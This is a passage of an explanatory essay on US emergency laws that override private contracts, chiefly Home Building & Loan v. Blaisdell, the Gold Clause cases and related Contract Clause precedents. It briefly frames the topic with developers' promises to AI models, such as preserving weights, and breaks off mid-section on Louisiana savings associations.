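# Emergency laws that override private contracts: the Blaisdell and Gold Clause cases, and promises made to AI models

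## What a contract obliges and which constitutional limits protect it

An emergency law that overrides private contracts is a statute, passed in a crisis, that delays, shrinks or cancels what existing promises require. During the Great Depression, the US Supreme Court twice ruled, each time by five votes to four, that a legislature could use such a law to release a promisor (the party who made a promise) from a valid promise, over the objection of the promisee who was counting on it. *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934) let Minnesota delay mortgage foreclosures. A year later, the rulings known as the Gold Clause Cases let Congress cancel private promises to pay in gold.

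Some AI developers have begun to make promises to their models, such as preserving a model's weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it) or paying it for cooperation. A law passed in an AI emergency could override such a promise even if the developer still wanted to keep it.

### Obligation and remedy

A contract's obligation is what the law binds the parties to do. The remedy is the legal procedure one party can use when the other fails to perform. Chief Justice John Marshall drew this distinction in 1819 and said a legislature could modify the remedy without impairing the obligation.

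Under a mortgage, the borrower must repay a loan with interest by a certain date. The lender's main remedy is foreclosure. Under the old common law, a borrower who missed the date lost the land, even if it was worth far more than the debt. Courts of equity, which could soften common-law rules, thought it unreasonable for a lender to keep what both sides had meant only as security. They let the borrower recover the land by paying the principal, interest and costs, a right called the equity of redemption. To end that right, the lender has to foreclose, normally by having the property sold at auction. The lender takes the debt out of the proceeds, and the borrower gets any surplus. If the proceeds fall short, the lender may be able to sue for the difference.

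Some states add a redemption period after the sale, during which the borrower can still recover the property by paying what is due. Until that period ends, the auction buyer cannot be sure of keeping the property.

In *Bronson v. Kinzie* (1843), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a state may change a creditor's remedy. In July 1838 John Kinzie gave Arthur Bronson a bond for $4,000, due in four years, and secured it with a mortgage on a half share in some houses and lots in Chicago. If Kinzie defaulted, Bronson could sell the property at public auction. Kinzie failed to pay the interest, and Bronson sued to foreclose in March 1841. In February, with the country in a depression, Illinois had passed two laws to relieve debtors. One gave borrowers twelve months after a foreclosure sale to redeem the property by repaying the auction price with 10 percent interest, and gave certain other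 creditors fifteen months to redeem it. The other forbade any sale for less than two-thirds of a value set by three local householders.

Neither law reduced Kinzie's debt, but the Court struck both down as applied to mortgages signed before the laws passed. Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted that a state may change the remedy considerably. It may shorten the time for bringing a suit, or exempt a farmer's implements and a mechanic's tools from seizure, even if collecting debts becomes slower and harder. But he reasoned that a law that abolished every remedy, or left one hardly worth pursuing, would not differ in substance from a law that declared the contract void.

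The redemption law shows how a delay impairs the obligation. A bidder at the auction had to pay at once for a house that Kinzie could take back at any time in the next year. If the house rose in value, Kinzie had good reason to redeem it, and the bidder got back only the price and the 10 percent. If it fell, the bidder was stuck with it. People bid less on such terms, and Bronson was relying on the auction price. Taney worried that a legislature could keep lengthening the period until the property became "unsaleable for anything like its value."

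If a lender is owed $4,000 today and a statute postpones payment without interest, the delay reduces the value of the claim. At a rate of 6 percent a year, the claim is worth about $3,770 today if the delay lasts one year, $2,230 if it lasts ten and $220 if it lasts fifty, even though the borrower still owes $4,000. Interest makes up for this loss only if somebody pays it, and a lender who cannot sell the property has little leverage over a borrower who doesn't pay.

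Justice John McLean, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had no way to draw its line. He argued that if the remedy is part of the contract, a week's delay impairs the contract as surely as a year's, and that it would be preposterous to allow three months and forbid four. Everyone also agreed that a state could abolish imprisonment for debt, even for old debts, although the threat of prison was often the creditor's best means of getting paid. Taney conceded that the line was hard to draw. McLean's objection is strong against any fixed number of days but weaker against a test based on how much of the lender's security is left, and later courts mostly used such a test, case by case. In the Heritage Foundation's *Obligation of Contract*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein calls the distinction between obligation and remedy "slippery". He points out that courts used it to accept small erosions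 of contract rights and reject large ones, while the Constitution's text treats all impairments alike.

### The Contract Clause

Article I, section 10 of the Constitution provides that "No State shall . . . pass any . . . Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts." This provision, known as the Contract Clause, came out of a debt crisis. After the Revolution, many Americans bought far more imported goods on credit than they could pay for. State legislatures helped them by suspending the collection of debts, delaying lawsuits and issuing paper money. Justice George Sutherland, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Blaisdell*, wrote that credit suffered so much that even the bonds of people who could undoubtedly pay sold only at discounts of 30, 40 or 50 percent. The legal historian James Ely, in *Brief of Professor James W. Ely, Jr. as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent*, filed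 in a Contract Clause case in 2018, argues that anger at this interference with contracts was a major reason for holding the Constitutional Convention of 1787.

The delegates heard the argument that emergencies could justify interfering in contracts. On August 28, 1787, Rufus King of Massachusetts proposed to bar the states from interfering in private contracts. George Mason of Virginia replied that unforeseen cases would arise in which some interference was essential. Mason's view lost, and the clause went into the draft on September 14. Luther Martin of Maryland, who voted against it, later told the state's House of Delegates that in a time of great public calamity a government might have a duty to close the courts for a while, or to let debtors pay by instalments.

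Sutherland thought this history settled the matter because the framers had considered and rejected an exception for hard times. The history is good evidence of what the clause's opponents feared, but weaker evidence of how its supporters would have judged a short delay on fair terms. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who wrote the majority opinion in *Blaisdell*, found the Convention debates of little help.

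According to Epstein's later Heritage Foundation essay, *The Obligation of Contracts Clause*, the clause covers every type of contract between private parties, not only loans, and Congress cannot waive it on a state's behalf. From 1810 the Supreme Court also applied it to a state's own contracts, including land grants and a college charter. Its main limit is that it protects only contracts made before the law in question. A lender who knows the rules beforehand can charge for them or refuse to lend. James Wilson of Pennsylvania told the Convention that King's proposal would prevent only "retrospective interferences", and in 1827 a divided Court upheld a state bankruptcy law as applied to debts that arose after its passage. The *Bronson* Court likewise left Illinois free to impose its redemption rules on all future mortgages.

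States also keep their police power, the general power to protect public health, safety, morals and welfare, and courts read it into every contract as an unwritten term. A state can therefore shut down a lottery it once authorized, even if contracts depend on it. The justices in *Blaisdell* disagreed over whether the same power lets a state postpone payment of a debt that remains lawful.

### The weaker limits on Congress

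The Contract Clause restricts only the states. Ely notes that the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to break contracts, because it authorizes federal bankruptcy laws. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. R.A. Gray & Co.* (1984), an employer challenged a federal statute that charged employers for leaving a shared pension plan, even if they had left up to five months before it passed. The U.S. Supreme Court declined the employer's request to apply the Contract Clause's principles to Congress, and said the framers had explicitly refused to hold federal laws on private contracts to the clause's requirements.

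The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause limits Congress by forbidding laws that are arbitrary or irrational, a standard the Court in *Gray* described as "less searching" than the one for states. A rational purpose is enough, and Congress can nearly always point to one. The Congressional Research Service's *When Congressional Legislation Interferes with Existing Contracts* (2012) found no successful due process challenge to a federal economic law that impaired private contracts.

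The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. This protection looks more promising for a promisee, because contract rights generally count as property, but the Supreme Court limited it in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the manufacturer's entire output for 1918 and told it not to fill Omnia's order. The Court denied Omnia compensation because it found that the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract.

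The *Omnia* rule does not cover a law aimed directly at existing contract rights. Courts then weigh the size of the loss, how far the law upset reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. The Congressional Research Service found that promisees "almost invariably lose" these cases too, though none of the cases involved extreme facts. Promisees do better if the government takes over their contract rights and uses them itself. They might also do better if they have already done the work they promised. When US sanctions forced some Americans to give up jobs with a Libyan oil company, a federal appeals court found no taking, partly because the work had not yet begun. It added that the answer would probably have been different if they had lost pay for work already done because of the sanctions.

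Even a promisee who wins such a claim gets only money. The override stays in force, and no court orders the promisor to perform. The money may be worth as much in dollars as performance, but it is a poor substitute when the thing promised has no market price.

According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts defer to Congress when it alters a contract between two private parties is that Congress has no stake of its own, so judges can treat it as neutral. Judges are more suspicious when a government rewrites its own debts.

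### Gold clauses and the debts of the Depression

The two laws of 1933 dealt with different kinds of promise. Congress's law overrode the gold clause, a contract term that promised payment in gold coin of the weight and fineness in force when the parties signed, or in its equivalent value. Reason's *Money* (1974), a magazine column, traces the clause to the Civil War, when the Union paid its bills with greenbacks, paper notes not backed by gold. By 1864 a greenback dollar was worth about a third of a gold dollar, so a lender who had advanced $1,000 in gold could be repaid in paper worth about $330. With a gold clause, the borrower would owe either the coin or about $3,000 in greenbacks.

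The four justices who dissented in the U.S. Supreme Court's Gold Clause Cases explained that the borrower had agreed to repay in coin containing 25.8 grains of gold to the dollar or, if coin was unobtainable, to pay whatever that weight of gold was worth in currency. The majority agreed about the purpose of such clauses, which the official syllabus of *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1935) describes as promises to pay money, with gold as a fixed measure of value to protect the lender if the currency lost value.

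For a long time the protection seemed to cost borrowers nothing. Under the gold standard the government set the dollar's value in gold, and the official price had been $20.67 an ounce since 1834. *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015) found gold clauses in most federal debt issued since the First World War, in many railway and utility bonds, and in commercial and home mortgages. In April 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt halted gold exports, stating that he aimed to raise commodity prices, and in January 1934 he raised the official price of gold to $35. At that price, a borrower bound by a gold clause would have owed $1.69 for every dollar of the original debt.

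Prices needed to rise because incomes and home values had fallen much more than debts. Wheelock (2008) reports in *Government Response to Home Mortgage Distress* that from 1929 to 1932, disposable income fell 41 percent and the value of housing about 26 percent, but home mortgage debt fell only 7 percent. Relative to income, that debt had grown by almost 60 percent. Many home loans were also short-term, with most or all of the principal due at the end, and borrowers expected to refinance at maturity. After thousands of banks and other lenders failed, even reliable borrowers could not find a new loan.

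Nonfarm foreclosures rose from 134,900 in 1929 to 252,400 in 1933, and by the start of 1934 as many as half of urban home mortgages were delinquent. States first tried mediation between borrowers and lenders. In February 1933 Iowa passed the first moratorium, a law that temporarily suspends the enforcement of debts without cancelling them, and within eighteen months 27 states had acted to limit or halt foreclosures. Minnesota passed its law in April 1933.

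## How Minnesota's mortgage moratorium worked and why the Court upheld it

Minnesota's act, approved on April 18, 1933, applied only to mortgages that borrowers had already signed, which are the contracts the Contract Clause protects. Lenders could still foreclose on later mortgages under the old terms. In the preamble, the legislature said that borrowers could find almost no credit and that houses and farms were selling at foreclosure for much less than they were worth. Often the price did not cover the debt, so the borrower lost the property and still owed the difference.

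Minnesota lenders could foreclose by advertisement, which meant publishing a notice and auctioning the property without a lawsuit, under a power written into the mortgage. The legislature thought these auctions could no longer draw fair bids, so it gave judges the power to slow the process.

### What the act required

Under the old law, a borrower like the Blaisdells had one year after the auction to redeem the property. The act let a judge lengthen that redemption period. Its fourth section, which the U.S. Supreme Court printed as a note to the *Blaisdell* opinion, laid down this procedure:

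1. The borrower applied to the county's district court before the redemption period ran out and gave the lender at least ten days' written notice. Serving the notice stopped the clock until the judge ruled.
2. The judge worked out the property's reasonable income or, if it had none, its reasonable rental value.
3. The judge set a new deadline, which could be any date that seemed "just and equitable" up to May 1, 1935. In return, the borrower had to pay all or a reasonable part of the income or rental value toward taxes, insurance, interest and the mortgage debt.
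4. A borrower who missed a payment lost the right to redeem thirty days later, and the buyer at the auction could then take possession. The same happened to a borrower who let the property go to ruin, once a judge had confirmed it.

The judge could revise these terms if circumstances changed. Some borrowers had too little time left to apply, so the act extended to May 18 any redemption period that would end within thirty days of its approval. Lenders could not sue for a deficiency, the part of the debt that the auction price did not cover, while the borrower still had time to redeem. A judge could also postpone an auction that had not yet taken place, but not for so long that the redemption period would run past May 1, 1935. The act expired on that date, or earlier if the emergency ended.

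The legislature left the debt unchanged. Interest kept running, the auction remained valid, and the buyer would still get full title if the borrower failed to redeem by the new deadline.

### The Blaisdells' house

In August 1928 the Blaisdells, a married couple in Minneapolis, mortgaged their house to the Home Building & Loan Association for a $3,800 loan. They lived in three of the house's fourteen rooms and offered the rest for rent. When they defaulted, the association foreclosed by advertisement, and on May 2, 1932 it bought the house at auction for $3,700.98, exactly what they owed. The Blaisdells had until May 2, 1933 to redeem the house, but they could not find a new loan. The moratorium became law two weeks before that deadline.

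According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Blaisdell v. Home Building & Loan Ass'n* (1933), the Blaisdells claimed that the house was worth $15,000 and earned $115 a month in normal times. The trial judge put its value at $6,000 and its rent at $40 a month. The judge extended their deadline to May 1, 1935 and ordered them to pay the full $40 for each month of the extension. Because the order came after the extension had begun, they had to pay double in August, September and October of 1933 to catch up.

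| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Auction price, equal to the whole debt | $3,700.98 |
| Taxes and insurance the association paid afterwards | $355.41 |
| The association's outlay, before interest | $4,056.39 |
| Market value of the house | $6,000.00 |
| The Blaisdells' payments, 24 months at $40 | $960.00 |
| Price to redeem on May 1, 1935 | $4,258.82 |

The lawyers for both sides worked out the last figure together. It includes interest, taxes and insurance, minus the $960 the Blaisdells paid. Even after that credit, it is $202.43 higher than the association's outlay, so the charges came to $1,162.43 and the payments covered about 83 percent of them. The outlay leaves out interest since the auction, so some of those charges had built up before the extension started. At an illustrative rate of 6 percent, the first year's interest on the auction price would be $222. The two years of delay would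 then have cost about $940, a little less than the Blaisdells paid.

So the association lost little or no income, but for two years it lost the house and the choice of when to get its money back. Without the act, in May 1933 it would have become the owner of a $6,000 house that had cost it $4,056 plus interest. It could have sold it and lent the money to someone else. Under the order, the Blaisdells stayed in possession and decided whether and when to repay.

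If the house had risen in value to $8,000 by the spring of 1935, the Blaisdells would have had good reason to redeem it for $4,258.82, and the association would have lost a gain of about $3,741. If the value had fallen to $3,000, they could have chosen not to redeem, leaving the association with a house worth half its 1933 value. The association could not have sued them for the shortfall, because its auction bid had already paid off the whole debt.

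The loan was still fairly safe, because the house could lose 29 percent of its value before it was worth less than the redemption price. American housing had lost about 26 percent of its value between 1929 and 1932, according to Wheelock's figures, so another fall of the same size would have used up most of that margin.

### The state court's doubts

The trial judge dismissed the Blaisdells' petition because the association objected that the act was unconstitutional. The Blaisdells appealed to the Minnesota Supreme Court and won. By then they had conceded that the act impaired the obligation of their mortgage, and the association had conceded that a state could impair contracts under its police power. The judges had to decide whether a depression was a good enough reason to do so.

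Justice Holt, who wrote the Minnesota Supreme Court's main opinion, had serious doubts about the act. He noted that depressions happen so often that they can scarcely count as emergencies. The depression of the 1780s was if anything worse than the one in the 1930s, and the framers adopted the Contract Clause anyway. He also found some merit in the argument that lenders would avoid a state whose legislature could change the terms of repayment. He upheld the act mainly because the US Supreme Court had allowed emergency rent control a decade earlier, which he thought settled the matter. Justice Loring would have ruled for the association without the rent decisions.

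Two other judges relied on the payments. Chief Justice Wilson wrote that he would have struck down an extension that gave the lender no compensation or protection. Justice Olsen thought that a bare extension to May 1935 might be unreasonable. Olsen also answered Holt's worry about recurring depressions, arguing that floods recur along the Ohio and the Mississippi, and earthquakes on the Pacific coast, yet nobody denies that they are emergencies. Olsen thought a judge should look at how much people are suffering, whatever the cause.

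The lone dissenter, Justice Stone, objected that the act left too much to the judge. Its only standard was "just and equitable", and it allowed a judge to award the lender only part of the rent. It also covered vacant land, office buildings and farmland held by speculators, and Stone could not see why the public had any interest in delaying foreclosure on those. He was inclined to accept a narrower law that protected people's homes and working farms by putting auctions under close judicial scrutiny during the emergency.

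### Hughes's argument

The association appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 1933 and ruled on January 8, 1934. Chief Justice Hughes, writing for the five-justice majority, argued that the state's power to grant this kind of relief was already part of the mortgage. This went beyond the Minnesota court's reasoning that the state had impaired the contract but was justified in doing so.

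Hughes began by saying that an emergency gives a government no new powers and removes no limits on the powers it has, because the framers wrote the Constitution during an emergency and set those limits with emergencies in mind. But an emergency can give a government reason to use a power it already has. Congress always has the power to wage war, but only a war gives it reason to use that power fully. Some provisions are so specific that no emergency could affect them, such as those that prevent a state from having a third senator or coining money. Hughes put the Contract Clause in a different class, because someone has to interpret "obligation" and "impairing."

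Minnesota had used its police power, which Hughes called the state's reserved power. He reviewed decades of cases in which this power had overridden private agreements. Landowners in South Carolina had agreed to keep a creek clear, and the state later authorized a dam across it. A company in Georgia had a contract for electricity at a fixed price, and a state commission raised the price. The Court had ruled for the state in both cases.

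Hughes also limited the power. A state may not adopt a policy of repudiating debts, destroying contracts or denying people the means to enforce them, but it may temporarily restrain enforcement after a fire, flood or earthquake. He reasoned that if a state can do that, it can do the same when the disaster has economic causes.

The association replied that in those older cases the state was regulating something in its own right, such as a waterway or the price of electricity. Nobody thought repaying a mortgage was harmful. Hughes conceded that this argument was more to the point than the association's others, but his direct answer was weak. He said only that the argument assumed temporary relief was not a legitimate aim, and he relied on the rent cases for the rest of his answer.

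In *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), the Court had upheld a law that let tenants in Washington, D.C., stay in their homes after their leases ran out if they paid a reasonable rent. Because Congress had passed that law, the landlord had to rely on the Due Process Clause. A companion case from New York, *Marcus Brown Holding Co. v. Feldman*, raised the Contract Clause. The landlord had promised the apartment to a new tenant from October 1920. A New York law let the old tenants stay until November 1922 if they paid a reasonable rent, overriding both their promise to leave and the landlord's agreement with the new tenant. The Court upheld that law too, reasoning that "contracts are made subject to this exercise of the power of the State".

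These cases are close to *Blaisdell*. In both New York and Minnesota, the owner waited about two years to get a property back and received a reasonable rent in the meantime. But the New York landlord still owned the building and could sell it, while the association could not get title. New York had also acted because homes were scarce, whereas Stone pointed out in his Minnesota dissent that there were vacancies everywhere in 1933.

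On January 4, 1934, four days before the ruling, Hughes wrote to a colleague in the majority that he wanted to expand the opinion in view of Sutherland's dissent. Justice Benjamin Cardozo had suggested the additional paragraphs and approved their text. In them, Hughes wrote that people had once seen a debt as a matter between two parties, but that the economy had become so interconnected that the state's own fundamental interests were now at stake. He rejected the idea that the Constitution's great clauses can have only the meaning that the framers, with the outlook of their time, would have given them. He quoted Chief Justice Marshall's remark that the Constitution was meant to be "adapted to the various crises of human affairs".

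### The five grounds

Hughes then gave five reasons why the act was valid.

1. Minnesota faced a real emergency. The legislature and the state's highest court had both found one. The state's attorney general told the justices that corn had sold for as little as eight cents a bushel, that iron production had fallen below 15 percent of normal, and that tax delinquency had reached 78 percent in one county.
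2. The legislature acted to protect a basic interest of society and not merely to favor particular individuals. Hughes gave this ground a single sentence. The facts behind it are the same ones, above all the number of people about to lose their homes and farms.
3. The relief had to suit the emergency and come with reasonable conditions, because these were perfectly valid mortgages. Borrowers had nowhere to refinance, and the act gave them time. The Minnesota court had noted that Congress had just provided funds for refinancing, so a borrower who got two more years had some prospect of a new loan.
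4. The conditions were reasonable. The debt remained whole, interest kept running, and the borrower paid rent that a judge had fixed. Hughes added that most lenders were companies, such as banks and insurers, which wanted their investment to be safe and had no wish to live in the house or work the farm.
5. The relief was temporary. It ended on May 1, 1935 at the latest, a judge could shorten an extension, and the act could not validly outlast the emergency. Hughes cited *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair*, a rent case from 1924, for the rule that courts may check whether an emergency still exists.

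Hughes spent the most time on the fourth ground. He compared the act to what courts of equity had long done for borrowers, such as setting the time and terms of a foreclosure sale or refusing to confirm a sale at a shockingly low price. Those courts could not have extended a redemption period fixed by statute, but the act let judges do so on equitable terms, and Hughes thought this was in keeping with the tradition. He rejected the association's due process claim in one sentence, for the same reasons.

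Hughes's statement about lenders was accurate but glossed over a large minority. According to the 1928 figures in Stone's dissent, banks, land banks and insurers held about 53 percent of real estate mortgages nationally. Individuals held almost 30 percent, and many of them were farmers or retired farmers counting on the income in old age. Hughes had anticipated this sort of objection, saying that a legislature may deal with the typical case.

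### Sutherland's dissent

Justice Sutherland, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the Constitution's meaning is fixed when the people adopt it, although it can apply to new things. For example, the power to regulate commerce covers railroads and aircraft because they carry commerce, even though the framers never saw them. He reasoned that if the Contract Clause originally barred a state from postponing debts during a depression, it still did in 1933, and the people could amend the Constitution if that proved inconvenient.

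Sutherland thought the clause was meant to bar debtor-relief laws, because the states had passed so many of them in the 1780s. Shortly before the Constitutional Convention, James Madison attacked a Virginia bill that would have spread private debts over three annual payments. The bill failed by one vote. David Ramsay, a historian who had sat in Congress in those years, wrote that South Carolina had passed at least six laws to help debtors in five years. By ratifying the Constitution, the state knowingly gave up the power to pass another one "on any emergency". Minnesota defended its law by pointing to a crisis, but Sutherland did not see how the same kind of crisis that had led the framers to forbid such laws could also be a reason to allow one.

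The precedents seemed to him just as clear. *Bronson v. Kinzie* followed the panic of 1837. In *Edwards v. Kearzey* (1878), lawyers defending North Carolina's protection of debtors' homes told the justices that the Civil War had left a third of the state's people paupers. The Court still struck the measure down as applied to debts that predated it, and warned that "policy and humanity" were dangerous guides. Three of the precedents, like *Blaisdell*, concerned extra time to redeem property after a foreclosure sale.

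| Case | State | Extra time to redeem | Rent for the lender meanwhile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bronson v. Kinzie* (1843) | Illinois | 12 months | None | Struck down |
| *Howard v. Bugbee* (1860) | Alabama | 2 years | None | Struck down |
| *Barnitz v. Beverly* (1896) | Kansas | 18 months | None | Struck down |
| *Blaisdell* (1934) | Minnesota | Up to 2 years | $40 a month | Upheld |

Kansas passed its law in 1893, during a panic that put more than half of the country's railroads into receivership. Chief Justice Wilson of Minnesota had argued that *Barnitz* didn't apply because nobody in that case had raised the police power or the hard times. Sutherland replied that the Kansas court had relied on the hard times in upholding the law, and that the U.S. Supreme Court justices knew it.

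He also attacked the majority's opening argument. If the act does not impair the obligation of contracts, the state can pass it at any time and needs no emergency. If it does, the Contract Clause forbids it, with no exception for emergencies. In his view, Hughes had said that an emergency cannot loosen a restriction on power and had then used one to do so.

Sutherland thought the reserved power did not justify the moratorium, because it covered a different situation. Suppose a distiller agrees to deliver whisky and the state then bans whisky. The contract ends, because both parties had assumed the business would remain legal. Now suppose the state leaves the whisky trade legal but gives every distiller two more years to deliver. No buyer agreed to that, and Sutherland called it absurd to read such an exception into the contract. The mortgage was like the second case, because lending and foreclosing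 remained lawful.

He did not think the $40 a month made up for this either. In his view, the association was entitled to own the house from May 1933, and so was already entitled to the rent. Minnesota had taken the house for two years and offered the association its own rent as compensation. He thought even full compensation would be inadequate. If a farmer promises wheat, he wrote, a state cannot let the farmer deliver corn of equal value, because the buyer did not bargain for corn. He ended by warning that constitutional provisions must be upheld "when they pinch, as well as when they comfort", or there is little point in having them.

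### How the two arguments hold up

Sutherland has the stronger historical argument. The legal historian Robert Palmer calls *Blaisdell* an undoubted watershed and says the Court replaced a rigid prohibition with a flexible one despite consistent precedent against debtor relief. The Independence Institute's *How the Contracts Clause was gutted* is harsher, arguing that Hughes replaced clear words with a balancing test that depends on the judges' own opinion of the law.

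Hughes's best reply is that most of the laws of the 1780s treated creditors much worse. Paper money and forced payment in goods left them with less than they had lent. The clause could be read as aimed at laws that made creditors poorer, and a delay with interest and rent might then fall outside it. But the Virginia instalment bill counts against that reading, because it would have spread payments over three years without cancelling the debts, and Madison still thought that no legislative principle could justify it.

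The late paragraphs of Hughes's opinion do not really answer the historical argument. Marshall's line about adapting to crises comes from a case about how broadly to read the powers of Congress, whereas the Contract Clause takes a power away from the states. Sutherland quoted a Michigan judge who said that restrictions are more likely than grants of power to become inconvenient in unforeseen circumstances, and that the proper remedy is an amendment. Hughes did not explain why a restriction should loosen when it becomes inconvenient.

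The charge of circular reasoning is weaker. If every contract contains an unwritten term that lets the state delay enforcement in a disaster, then a delay within that term does not impair the contract. The emergency determines whether the term applies, much as a storm determines whether a shipping company may invoke a bad-weather clause. Hughes's position is consistent on that reading. Whether the term existed at all is still disputed, and considering what a careful lender would have expected in August 1928 helps answer that. Such a lender would have known that the Court had struck down three extensions of this kind and that Minnesota's own courts had ruled the same way. But the rent cases, decided seven years earlier, had allowed a two-year delay with compensation.

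Sutherland dealt with those cases in a few sentences. He said the Court had given the Contract Clause little more than casual attention in them, and noted that their author later said they had gone "to the verge of the law". That is a reason to be cautious about extending them. But the justices in *Marcus Brown* did consider the clause and ruled against the landlord. A judge who rejected the Minnesota act had to distinguish or overrule that decision, and Sutherland expressly declined to go through the differences.

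This is also why some scholars see less of a break. In *Blaisdell*, a chapter-length study of the case and the justices' deliberations, Tushnet (2022) argues that Hughes's opinion departed less dramatically from precedent than people said at the time. Samuel Olken takes a view closer to Palmer's. In an abstract posted on Legal History Blog (*Olken on Hughes's Blaisdell Opinion*, 2014), he describes the ruling as a significant step in the Court's changing treatment of economic liberty. Both views can be partly right, since Hughes built his argument from existing cases that no majority had used before to postpone an ordinary debt.

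The two sides disagreed about compensation because they differed on what the association had bargained for. Hughes treated the mortgage as security for a loan, so the association was owed its money with interest, and based on the figures it was likely to receive both. Sutherland thought the association was entitled to own the house as of May 2, 1933. In his view, it lost the chance to own a $6,000 property for about $4,056 plus interest, and the rent did not compensate for that loss. The old equity rule that mortgaged property is only security supports Hughes. But the law already applied that rule by giving borrowers a year to redeem, and the association had made its loan on the understanding that the right to redeem would end after that year.

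Sutherland predicted "gradual but ever-advancing encroachments" on contracts, but the Court resisted them for some years. An essay published by the Federalist Society disputes the textbook story that *Blaisdell* ended enforcement of the Contract Clause, noting that the justices unanimously enforced the clause five months later. *Forgotten Cases* (2018), a study of that later ruling, counts twenty cases over the next few years in which the Court limited *Blaisdell*'s reach. It dates the clause's collapse to after the Second World War, when judges read *Blaisdell* far more broadly than the justices behind it had intended. If that is right, Sutherland was wrong about the 1930s but had reason to worry about how later courts would use the opinion.

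### What carried the decision

The emergency alone cannot explain the decision, since the Court had struck down relief laws in earlier depressions that were about as bad. The limit on the length of the delay is not enough either, because the extensions in Illinois, Alabama and Kansas also had fixed lengths, none longer than Minnesota's. The clearest difference is the rent, which Hughes himself used to distinguish the earlier cases. He noted that in *Bronson* nothing secured the rental value for the lender during the extra year, and that in *Barnitz* the income went to the borrower except for what was needed for repairs and upkeep.

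The Illinois law did give the auction buyer 10 percent interest if the borrower redeemed. But a borrower who let the year run out paid nothing for that year, while the Blaisdells had to pay every month whether they redeemed or not, and would lose the house thirty days after they stopped.

Two of the Minnesota judges who upheld the act had said that an extension alone would trouble them or change their vote. In *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court similarly said that nearly all the Depression moratoria had mainly made lenders wait, on the assumption that payment of the debt with interest would make up for the delay. That assumption holds only if the debt survives in full. Hughes had ruled out repudiation even in an emergency, so he would not have accepted a law that gave the association $40 a month but cancelled part of the Blaisdells' debt.

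The payments alone were not enough for Hughes, who also required an emergency and a time limit. He did not say whether a state could impose the same delay, with the same payments, in an ordinary year. He upheld the act only "as here applied", to a couple whom a judge had ordered to pay the full rental value. But the act also allowed a judge to order just "a reasonable part" of the rent, as Stone had complained. A lender who got $15 a month for a house that could earn $40 would have had a much stronger case than the association.

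## Debt-relief laws the Court struck down and moratoria that outlasted the emergency

Between May 1934 and February 1936, the justices struck down relief laws in four cases without dissent, although they had split five to four in upholding Minnesota's act. Two of the cases came from Arkansas, one came from Louisiana, and the fourth concerned an act of Congress.

### Two Arkansas laws

Ralph Thomas and his wife ran a harness business in Little Rock and fell behind on the rent. In August 1932 their landlord's agent, the W. B. Worthen Company, won a judgment against both of them for $1,200. Ralph Thomas died on March 5, 1933, and his wife was due $5,000 from his life insurance. Five days later the company served a writ on the insurer, which gave the company a lien on that money. On March 16 the legislature barred creditors from taking any insurance money owed to Arkansas residents, and the state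 courts released the lien.

In *W. B. Worthen Co. v. Thomas* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company. Mrs. Thomas still owed it rent, but a law exempting life insurance money from creditors' claims had kept it from collecting. Chief Justice Hughes objected that the exemption had no limit of time or amount and did not depend on need, so business owners could shelter their profits from creditors by putting them into life insurance. The legislature had declared an emergency, but Hughes found that the law did not tailor its relief to that emergency.

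Justice Sutherland and the other *Blaisdell* dissenters agreed with the result but saw no important difference between this law and Minnesota's. They reasoned that if the Constitution forbids impairing contracts, a court may not excuse an impairment because it is small or brief. Justice McLean had made nearly the same point in *Bronson*, but used it to argue for upholding the Illinois laws.

*Thomas* was an easy case. Hughes cited a 1921 decision in which the Court had already refused to let a state exempt insurance money from older debts.

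The other Arkansas case, *W. B. Worthen Co. v. Kavanaugh* (1935), was closer to *Blaisdell* because it concerned delay. In July 1930 a street improvement district in Little Rock issued $31,000 in bonds, secured by assessments on the lots that benefited from the work. If an owner did not pay, the district could have the lot sold. In March 1933 the legislature passed three acts that slowed every step of this process.

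| Step | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to pay after notice | 30 days | 90 days |
| Wait before the collector reported nonpayment | None | 90 days |
| Time to answer the lawsuit | 5 days | 6 months |
| Time to pay after judgment | 10 days | 12 months |
| Wait before the sale | 20 days | 6 months |
| Total before the sale | About 65 days | At least 2½ years |
| Penalty for not paying | 20 percent, plus costs and lawyers' fees | 3 percent |

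The old law gave owners either two or five years after the sale to redeem the property, depending on how one read an unclear statute, but the buyer took possession at once and kept the rents. The new laws set the redemption period at four years and left the owner in possession. A bondholder therefore had no effective remedy for at least six and a half years, and could not make anyone pay even the interest in the meantime. At 6 percent, $1,000 paid six and a half years late without interest is worth about $685.

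Justice Cardozo, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, pointed out that owners had lost their incentive to pay promptly and now had every reason not to pay at all. Someone who owed $100 had faced a $20 penalty, and now faced $3 for a delay of two and a half years. Owners did not have to show that they were unable to pay. Cardozo also repeated Taney's worry that outsiders would not bid at auctions if they had to wait four years for possession.

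Cardozo did not say how much delay would have been acceptable. He considered the changes together and left open whether any one of them would have been valid alone. He also said he was stating only the outermost limits of a state's power. No lawyer appeared to defend the Arkansas laws, so the justices heard only the bondholders' side.

Arkansas courts soon had to decide whether the ruling also protected bonds that a district had issued after March 1933 to replace older ones. In *Arkansas Mortgage & Securities Co. v. Street Improvement Dist. No. 419*, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that it did, because the new bonds merely acknowledged the old debt. Bondholders who had agreed to a refinancing therefore kept their protection.

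### Louisiana's savings associations

A building and loan association pools its members' savings and lends the money on mortgages. If an association could not pay every withdrawal request within sixty days, Louisiana required it to set aside half its receipts for the members waiting to withdraw and pay them in the order in which they had asked.

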